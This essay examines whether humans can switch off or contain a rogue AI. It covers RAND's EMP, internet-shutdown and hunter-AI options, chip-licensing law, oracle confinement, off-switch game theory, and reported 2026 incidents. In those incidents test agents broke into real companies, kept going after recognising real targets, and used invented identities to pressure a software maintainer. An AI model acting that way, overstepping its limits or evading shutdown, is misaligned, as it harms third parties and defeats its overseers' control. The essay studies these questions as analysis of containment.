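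Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what the United States could do about an AI whose goals lead it to threaten people on a large scale. In his scenario, the AI is deeply integrated into important systems, can act both online and in the physical world, and can function without human maintainers. It has spread around the world or is about to, and the authorities have already concluded that a catastrophe is likely and imminent. Vermeer considers only options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, which leaves nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools that attack the rogue AI.

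#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse. The earliest part of the pulse creates sudden voltages in anything that conducts electricity. Longer wires pick up more voltage, but at the peak strength normally assumed, 50,000 volts per metre, even a conductor one centimetre long picks up about 500 volts, which may be enough to destroy small components attached to it.

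The peak covers a fairly small area. To reach it on the ground, the warhead generally has to explode below 100 kilometres. The pulse may then cover more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them receive more than three quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. For the world he supposes, as an extreme example, that a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would need covering:

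0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and nobody knows how long it takes to recover.

Even then the chips might survive. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field inside about tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. Vermeer thinks the only way to learn the real effect would be to set off a pulse. A pulse could damage power grids more reliably than computers, but people depend on the grids too. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack could leave humanity worse off than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

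Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option, and the case against it is even stronger than his list of risks suggests. As he points out, if the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power to those sites. A pulse would be useful mainly when they don't know, and they would then have to cover the most land and use the most warheads.

#### Shutting down the internet

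A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt one.

One method uses the border gateway protocol, through which networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone companies withdrew their announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. However, most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change. It might also be possible to revoke the certificates that five regional registries control for a more secure version of the protocol, but few networks use that version so far.

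Another plan targets the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable plan. But many smaller servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also do without the directory, which Vermeer calls a solution to a human problem, by storing the numerical addresses it needs.

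The remaining way is to disconnect cables. Submarine cables reportedly carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of cables could probably disrupt most traffic. But the world has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and the private networks of large companies. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer judges it physically impossible in the time available.

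A partial shutdown of the internet would still do enormous harm, since payments, public safety, traffic control and parts of the power supply rely on it. Every existing copy of the AI would keep running, and people would have to find them without the internet to coordinate the search. The option is unattractive because a modern economy needs nearly all of its connections, while a capable AI needs only a few.

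#### AI against AI

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI is using and occupy the processors with useless calculations. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would need to be very good at breaking into computers, and Vermeer thinks it is fair to assume they would be in a world where a rogue AI already is.

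The risk is losing control of such tools. Vermeer would like the vermin to have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it against them. The hunter may need so much freedom to win that humans can't control it. But it could run openly in large data centres, while the rogue AI would be limited to whatever hardware it could break into. The concentration of chips in a few companies would then be an advantage, provided the companies still controlled their own sites.

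Vermeer finds these tools more likely to work than the other options but highly speculative. They would do less damage to infrastructure, unless they escaped control and became a second emergency. He also considers using the AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the tools need a network to reach the AI's copies, so shutting down the internet too early would protect the copies from them.

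He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread around the world. He also thinks governments should plan together before a crisis, so that they can respond quickly at the local and national level instead of resorting to one drastic global act. Because no good remedy is available, he considers prevention even more important.

Vermeer's conclusions don't cover local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. He deliberately leaves these out because they don't have global reach, so his paper is no evidence that they fail while an AI is still in a few known places. The AI he imagines is also far more independent than any system today. The paper does establish that if an AI isn't stopped locally early on, there is no good substitute later.

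### Building the lever in advance

Several proposals would make chips easier to locate or switch off. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed an AI chip that works only with a valid authorisation. Axios describes the idea as an operating licence. In a renewable version, an authority would issue each chip a digitally signed permit with an expiry date. The chip would check the signature and the date, and would stop working when the permit expired until it received a new one.

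The main attraction of expiring permits is that a chip stops unless somebody renews its permit. Authorities could halt a cluster they had never found, because its owner could not renew the permits without identifying it. With 30-day permits issued on different days, a chip whose renewal the authority refuses would run for another 15 days on average. One-day permits would cut that to half a day, but a fault lasting more than a day at the licensing office would stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals. Whoever ran the office would also have a great deal of power.

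Tracking requires less of a chip, which only has to prove where it is. One method measures how quickly the chip answers a signed message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the computer that sent the message. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer without copying the secret key inside it. Tracking doesn't switch anything off, but it would help the authorities find unlisted hardware.

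The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, has proposed going further, with an international agreement to consolidate AI chips in known places. If it worked, the chips would be in known data centres rather than hidden, and a local stop would be feasible. But states would first have to find the chips, then trust each other not to keep a hidden reserve. The agreement would also have to lower its limit on private clusters as models became cheaper to run.

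One objection to all these proposals is that the owner of a chip can open it, alter its software, or try to extract its key. CNAS accepts that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

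There is fairly good evidence that chips can be tracked when their owner cooperates. Reuters has reported that Google already tracks its own AI chips for security, and the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chip. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, however, and Newsroom America notes that Nvidia did not confirm his account. None of this shows that tracking would still work if an owner with a good laboratory and a strong reason to cheat tried to defeat it.

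The harder problem for anyone who wants to stop a rogue AI is covering enough chips. A new requirement wouldn't change existing chips that lack the mechanism, many of which will keep working for years. CNAS suggests that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip has it. China has little reason to let an American authority decide whether its chips run, and it is building its own chip industry.

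Even buyers in friendly countries may hesitate to depend on chips that another government can locate, and more so on chips it can switch off. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* say that mandatory tracking would discourage exports, and trade groups warn that Chinese competitors would gain customers. Both have a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is plausible. If they are right, a tracking rule would reduce the share of the world's chips that it covers.

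### Chip-security law in late 2026

In early December 2026 the United States had no law requiring chip tracking, but it was close to passing one. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

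The Chip Security Act's reach is narrow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also counts "periodic" inspections as a sufficient mechanism, and Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The bill would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where the five largest owners are based.

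The act would let officials locate a chip but not disable it, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. The bill would bring something like the CNAS idea before Congress, though it is only an announcement so far.

Other measures are already in force. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nvidia then said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software was covering more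 than 100,000 chips. That is about a tenth of the number that analysts think has reached China through grey markets.

All of these rules are meant to keep American chips away from Chinese companies. They create records of where chips are and who rents them, which could help someone looking for a rogue AI. But the rules were not designed as an off switch and do not work as one.

### Could an AI outlast the people who maintain it?

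A more basic argument for human control of the physical resources is that an AI depends on people to keep running. It needs constant electricity, replacement parts every few weeks or months, and new chips every few years. People run the power stations, repair the lines, swap the failed parts and operate the chip factories, so an AI that destroyed or disabled humanity would destroy itself.

At present this seems right, and the electricity would probably fail long before the chips did. Suppose 5% of an AI's chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. After ten years, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would still work. But a power grid needs operators to balance it, fuel deliveries, and crews to repair it after storms, and without them much of it could fail within days or weeks. A site with its own solar panels and batteries might last longer on much less power, until something broke that no machine could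 fix.

Chip-making depends even more heavily on people. TSMC alone made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS, and its factories rely on machines that only a few specialists can service. American lawmakers already treat this servicing as a lever against China. Eastland reports that one measure attached to the defence bill would require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted chip-making machines for Chinese customers.

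So an AI with long-term goals has a reason to keep people alive and working. That is a good argument that an AI wouldn't suddenly attack all of humanity if it intended to survive the attack, but a much weaker argument that humans would stay in control. The AI needs the work of only some people, and they needn't know what they are working for. Electricians who repair data centres today generally don't know which models run there. To withhold their labour, workers would have to know about the problem, agree about it, and accept losing their pay and the electricity that they and everyone else use.

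The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its own future and judges it correctly. A system that pursues a short-term goal, or misjudges what it depends on, could do terrible damage before a loss of power shut it down.

Robots could end AI's dependence on human workers. Vermeer's scenario assumes that robots or something like them have already done so, since his AI can function without human maintainers. To replace people permanently, robots would have to do every job in a very long chain, from mining and refining to chip-making and grid repair, as well as build and repair other robots. If even one essential task still required people, they would have a veto. So the dependence could last a long time, even after robots had taken over most industrial jobs.

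Lasting ten years is much easier than lasting forever. An AI that already had millions of chips would not need a chip factory during that time. It would need robots that could replace parts in a data centre, keep a few power plants running and repair one another, with a stock of spares for whatever they couldn't make. It might then use the ten years to work out how to last longer. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), is about preparing for the point where robotics and frontier AI converge. Companies have an ordinary reason to bring that point closer, since a data centre or power plant that needs fewer technicians is cheaper to run. As robots replace those technicians, fewer people are left who could stop the machines by refusing to work.

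## Can people close the channels an AI acts through?

If nobody can switch an AI off, people may still be able to limit what it can reach. A model with no network connection and nobody reading its output has little effect on the world beyond using electricity. Closing a channel can also be less disruptive than a shutdown, because work that goes through other channels continues. But somebody opened each channel to get something done, and closing it means giving that up.

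### An AI that only answers questions

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford examined a very strict version of this idea in their 2011 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*. An *oracle* is a confined AI that can only answer questions in text. Its keepers would give it no arms or other moving machinery, and no way to reach other computers. They would also favour crude barriers, since an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a shorter account.

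The remaining channel is the text of the oracle's answers. The paper suggests restricting these to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow any attempt to manipulate people or pass on a hidden message. It would still not be very slow, because twenty such answers can form 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different sequences. If the oracle may instead give a probability to three digits, it has roughly 1,000 possible replies to each question, and one reply can carry as much information as six of the simpler ones, but people would need to ask fewer follow-up questions.

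The keepers could also check a random sample of answers, choosing the sample only after the oracle has replied. Suppose they check 1,000 and find no lies. An oracle that lied 0.3% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so they can be fairly confident that it lies less often than that. But an oracle that lies slightly less often could still tell almost 300 lies in 100,000 answers, and a single lie might do serious harm. The test also works only for questions that people could have answered themselves, which are the ones they least need an oracle for.

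The main objection to such schemes is that any useful channel also lets the AI influence people. An answer is useful only if it changes what somebody does, and a single "yes" can commit a government to building a dam. The paper accepts that narrowing the output does not stop an oracle from using its answers to steer people. It also mentions games in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and someone else played the gatekeeper, who would earn $10 by refusing to release him. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. Five games is a small sample, and a person with $10 at stake may give in more easily than a guard responsible for protecting a city.

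The objection shows that no useful channel is perfectly safe, but some are still much safer than others. An oracle that can only persuade has fewer ways to do harm than one that can also build things, so the paper treats imperfect confinement as worthwhile. Companies have since moved away from confinement and built agents, which people buy because they can act. But in 2026 developers still relied on confinement when testing a new model's capabilities.

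### Tests that were connected to the internet

A network connection is the widest channel most agents have. People can remove it altogether or restrict it to a list of approved addresses. Without a connection, an agent can't look anything up, download software or use a customer's online services. Even safety testers are reluctant to give it up. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI companies, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that simulated attacks are less realistic without internet access, because real attackers use it.

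Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes some of Irregular's tests, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all.

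The most serious harm came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model broke into the real company, obtaining login details and access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application.

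The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early, then reasoned itself back into believing that everything was simulated. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This may mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

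Anthropic began notifying the organisations, and said it would monitor its tests continuously and check its suppliers' arrangements more rigorously. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first review had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

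Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company during one of Irregular's tests, again because the internet connection was open. The harm is less clear, though an unnamed source told the journalist Jyoti Mann that the model had changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta said the model had neither escaped the test environment nor carried out a sophisticated attack, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Senator Blunt Rochester's office nevertheless asked in a 2026 letter how Meta contains its models and who may authorise tests with reduced safeguards.

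Google's case dates from May but became public only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), a Gemini model got into three companies' systems in separate runs of an exercise run by Irregular. Google says the model did no damage and stopped each time it identified a target as real. Google has informed the three companies but not named them publicly, so outsiders can't check the claim about damage. Irregular has since changed its testing process.

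Three of the world's largest AI developers had relied on the same supplier, Irregular, to keep a channel closed, so these disclosures are not independent evidence of how often confinement fails. Irregular traces the incidents to the same underlying issue, in a scenario whose invented company name matched a real website that its staff had overlooked. Anthropic's account includes two further scenarios, but in those too the machines at Irregular had an unintended internet connection.

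### Open doors and broken locks

A confined AI can reach the outside world because people left a channel open by mistake or because it broke through one they had closed. Developers can prevent further mistakes by checking connections before each test. Stopping an AI that breaks through closed channels requires stronger barriers, and developers may not know how strong those barriers need to be.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the second explanation, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in their confinement. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support the first. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) makes this distinction, although some later headlines described the Google case as an escape. At Anthropic, a false statement in the prompt that there was no internet made the mistake worse, because it gave the models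 a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. A writer from a security company notes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the instructions described different boundaries from those the technology enforced.

The open connection made the intrusions possible, but it doesn't fully explain them, because models used it in only a small number of runs. In the scenario with the unlucky name, Irregular had given the models the internal addresses where they should look for the target, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. The firm says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

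The affected companies also had their own security, but the models got past it, mostly because of weak passwords or exposed login details. This is some evidence for the second explanation, but Irregular says most frontier models would have found the company with the unlucky name easy to break into. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, that vulnerable systems are now so easy to find that an AI can discover them by accident. A developer who leaves its own channel open is therefore relying on the security of every system its AI can reach online.

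Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents of this kind, but says this may change as models improve. Researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Anthropic and Irregular have an interest in attributing these incidents to faulty settings, which are easier to fix than a model's behaviour, but the evidence supports that explanation in these cases.

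### Ten runs out of 122

In an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, staff had opened the channel on purpose, so neither explanation fits. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous requests and actions. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

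In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. When a volunteer maintainer had doubts, the agent used invented identities to press for approval, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, though it says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It stopped all the runs within an hour of its first security alert. It has since begun building tighter network controls and live monitoring for such tests, and adding checks that each task can be solved by permitted means.

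The overall rate is 10 out of 122, or about 8%, but it varied widely between models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

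The 8% is not a rate for ordinary use, because the agents had open internet access, disabled classifiers and an order to break into something. Many commercial agents have internet access, but rarely in combination with the other two conditions. The classifiers might have blocked some of the 19 actions, and without open internet access the agents could not have reached real people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't explain every case, because in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed.

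The 10 runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. A single agent's decision may therefore have raised the count in several runs.

Anthropic's first review found successful intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. Most of the intrusion attempts AISI counted failed, whereas Anthropic counted successful ones. Anthropic's total also included a wide range of tests, while AISI used two difficult challenges with open internet access. Such rates depend heavily on the task and settings, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

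### Accounts, money and machines

An account lets an agent act in someone's name. A company can close this channel by giving the agent no passwords, or narrow it with credentials that expire after an hour and open only one folder. But an assistant needs access to a mailbox to answer email, so people who want that help have to accept some of the risk. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

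Mailboxes also connect agents to one another. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), warns that email, chat and shared documents could give a worm, a program that copies itself from one system to the next, what it needs to spread between personal agents. A company can cancel every credential it has issued to its own agent, but not those that strangers have left exposed. In two of Google's three cases, the model got in with login details that someone had left in public.

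Money is easier to restrict because payments already pass through banks and companies that keep records. The owner can give an agent no funds, set a spending limit or require a person to approve each payment. Requiring approval for every payment makes the agent much less useful, but limiting payments to new recipients usually has little effect on its usefulness.

One incident reported by Anthropic accidentally tested money and identity checks. Mythos 5 sought an online account, which required an email address, and the email service required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a number, all of which failed, and then found an email service that didn't require one. The checks worked wherever they existed, but they close a channel only if every provider of an equivalent service applies them. Strict checks also shut out people who have no phone or identity papers.

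Universal identity checks can stop an AI from opening a bank account in its own name and give investigators a person to question afterwards, but they can't establish who decides what an account pays for. If a company gives its agent a payment card, or a willing accomplice lends it an account, every check will correctly identify a real customer. Spending limits then help only against plans that need a lot of money. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Hindustan Times that loss-of-control events like those of 2026 could easily occur in financial markets. A trading agent would already have large sums and permission to move them quickly.

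An AI can act on the physical world through connected machines without anyone's help. Their owners can disconnect them, or fit limits that no software can change, such as a valve that can't open beyond a safe flow. The oracle proposal likewise recommended physical barriers over clever controls. But a laboratory that disconnects its instruments loses the experiments an agent could have run overnight, and some companies are moving towards more connection. Anthropic is previewing a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, offering it first to research laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

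An ordinary computer can also be such a machine if it runs whatever it receives. The security company in the Mythos 5 incident had a scanner that automatically installed new software to check it for threats. The model had no information that the company existed and didn't need to persuade anyone there.

### People who do what an AI asks

An AI that can pay or persuade someone doesn't need robots for physical work. It could order a part from a shop and hire a technician to install it, using the same websites as any other customer. The shop and the technician might each do a harmless piece of a job that both would refuse if they knew the whole plan. If the shop checked the customer's identity, the staff would learn whose name was on the order, but not what the part was for.

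The agents in AISI's tests did not hire anyone. They asked people to do tasks at a computer, such as approving code or running a file, and AISI says it had never before seen a model direct such manipulation at real people. It remains uncertain how far the agents understood that the people were real. The volunteer's refusal helped prevent harm, as did the caution of a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

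Vigilance is a weaker defence when an AI can approach many people. Suppose each person refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 20 people all refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the AI would probably find someone who agrees. The 95% is an illustration, and people would refuse less often if AI systems remained as persuasive as recent experiments suggest.

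People can't close this channel without ignoring everything an AI produces, but they can narrow it. If every sensitive request needs approval from two people who judge independently and equally well, the chance that a given request succeeds falls from 5% to 0.25%. The AI would then have about a 95% chance of failing with all 20 requests. The second approval takes someone's time on every sensitive request, including the honest ones, and the gain disappears if that approval becomes a formality.

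## What changes if the AI works against its controllers?

A shutdown procedure that works in 99 of 100 situations will fail in about one accident in a hundred, because accidents happen regardless of whether the procedure would work. An AI working against its controllers can make the same procedure fail every time if it can bring about the one situation where the procedure doesn't work.

People who worry about an AI working against its controllers usually argue that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays on and has resources. They add that a capable system can foresee a possible shutdown attempt, plan for it, and act before its controllers see any need to switch it off.

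### Why chimpanzees never switched humanity off

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the oracle paper, once asked in a talk why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never flicked the off switch on humanity, though they had reasons to. According to IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, he answered that people are an intelligent adversary that can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would be much better at this.

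The comparison between chimpanzees and humans shows that having a good reason to stop someone doesn't give you the means to do it. But it understates humans' control over AI, because chimpanzees never had any such control over humans. They didn't build people, decide what people learned, or own anything people needed to stay alive. AI developers are more like chimpanzees who raised the first humans in cages and kept the keys. Those chimpanzees would have had a much better chance of staying in control, though it's hard to be sure the cages would have held for long.

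Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book about superintelligence, that people can't count on pulling the plug because a smart AI "escapes before you know there's an issue." To do this, the AI has to hide its plans, find an open channel, and have hardware elsewhere that its controllers can't quickly find. If it lacks any of these, pulling the plug may still work. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can find open channels, which is much less than escaping for good. But the incidents don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares either, because they are describing a much more capable system than any that exists today.

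### Staying on as a means to an end

An AI might plan an escape even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The usual explanation is that survival is a useful intermediate goal, an idea researchers call *instrumental convergence*. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that is indifferent to its own existence still has to stay on until it has fetched the coffee. Money, computing power and access to other machines are also useful for many goals.

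*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the argument that AI systems will probably avoid shutdown because staying on raises their chances of achieving a wide range of goals, so systems with those goals will probably try to stay on. Thorstad objects that a system can have several goals at once. Suppose an agent values finishing a report at 10 and obeying its operator at 30. If the operator orders it to stop, carrying on would gain it 10 and lose it 30, so it stops, even though staying on would help it finish the report. If the values were reversed, it would carry on. The argument therefore has to assume that the system's other goals don't outweigh its reasons to stay on. Developers train models to follow instructions, so this assumption isn't obviously true, but they can't yet check it by measuring the strength of each goal from the model's weights.

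Thorstad adds that an argument that AI will cause human extinction must also show that systems would avoid shutdown even when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a system might have. This is a reasonable reply to predictions of extinction, but it gives weaker support to the claim that people will stay in charge. An AI that evades a stop order to complete a fraud has escaped human control without causing extinction.

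Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to support the pessimistic view with a mathematical model, which Thorstad also examines. In the model, a system that did well in training meets a new situation, where it can shut down or continue in various ways. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training settles nothing about new situations, so every set of values that fits the training is equally likely. If the system cares enough about the future, for any set of values that favours shutdown they can construct an equally likely set that favours continuing. With one way to continue, the chance that the system prefers to shut down is at most a half, and it falls as the number of ways to continue grows.

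Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. An AI model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. He is right that AI models apply lessons to new cases, and this removes most of the formal model's force. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably they do so with a lesson about stopping.

### The off-switch game

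A request to stop is also evidence that somebody expects harm if the system continues. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, built a small model in which this evidence gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The machine is considering an action that is worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, while the machine has only probabilities for it but aims to do what is best for the human. The machine can act without asking the human, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the machine off when U is negative, so the result is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0.

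Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is therefore never worse than the machine's best alternative, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The options are then worth

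- acting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The machine gains 6 by deferring, because the human blocks the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1 when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the machine should defer even to someone only slightly better than a coin toss.

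But that generous margin depends on the machine being unsure whether the action is good. If it puts the probability of +10 at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only if it expects the human to err less than about 2% of the time. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a machine can be just as certain when it is wrong. It also relies on its own estimate of the human's error rate, so a machine that underrates people will override them when it shouldn't.

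Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful. The incentive shrinks as the machine learns what the human wants. The model also assumes that the human is the only source of information about U. If there were another source, the machine might disable its switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

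The result also depends on shared aims. Suppose a machine gets 10 from an action whether or not it harms the human. If the human permits the action only in the 70% of cases where it is good for her, the machine gets 7 on average by deferring and 10 by acting. Her reasons for refusing don't affect its payoff, so it does better to disable the switch. The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that there is no control problem where interests coincide. That is a little harsh, because the game shows how a machine with good aims could still go wrong through overconfidence, but the result offers no protection against an AI whose aims conflict with ours.

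Thorstad reviews another approach, which is to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run ten. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets ten. An indifferent agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5. Thorstad considers this loss of performance a serious drawback. An operator might accept it for an agent with dangerous powers, though a competitor might not.

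### When a successor is also a threat

Gans argues that even an AI with aims that conflict with ours might hold back from seeking power. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, in an economy where a stronger party can take everything a weaker one has. The AI starts with no power. If it could become stronger just by spending resources, under fairly broad conditions it would keep doing so until it could take everything.

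Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that only an AI that specialises in power can gain it. The paperclip AI would therefore have to create a successor whose goal is to accumulate power. The successor would become stronger than its creator and spend all the resources on becoming stronger still, leaving none for paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the successor on. It could still create research AIs, because they wouldn't take resources from anyone and would have the same reason not to create a power-seeker. Without the successor, the paperclip AI would have to get its materials by trade, and humans would be no worse off.

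The argument depends heavily on the creator being sure to lose. Suppose an AI makes 10 paperclips a day alone, and would make 10,000 with a loyal successor and none with a disloyal one. If it cares only about the average number of paperclips, it should create the successor whenever the chance of loyalty is above 0.1%. Gans doubts that an AI would be better than people at giving a successor the right goal, because a successor that can't be certain its job is done has a reason to keep itself running and gather more power. That is a reason to expect trouble, but it hardly shows that the chance of loyalty is below 0.1%.

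The assumption about specialists looks weaker now than it did in 2018. A single general-purpose model can already write software, persuade people and break into computers, so it may not need a separate AI to acquire power. It could also run more copies of itself, whose goals might differ less from its own than a specialist's would. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can improve while keeping its original goals, and says his paper can't settle whether that is possible. His model also doesn't rule out people building the power-seeking AI themselves.

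### Do present systems have goals of their own?

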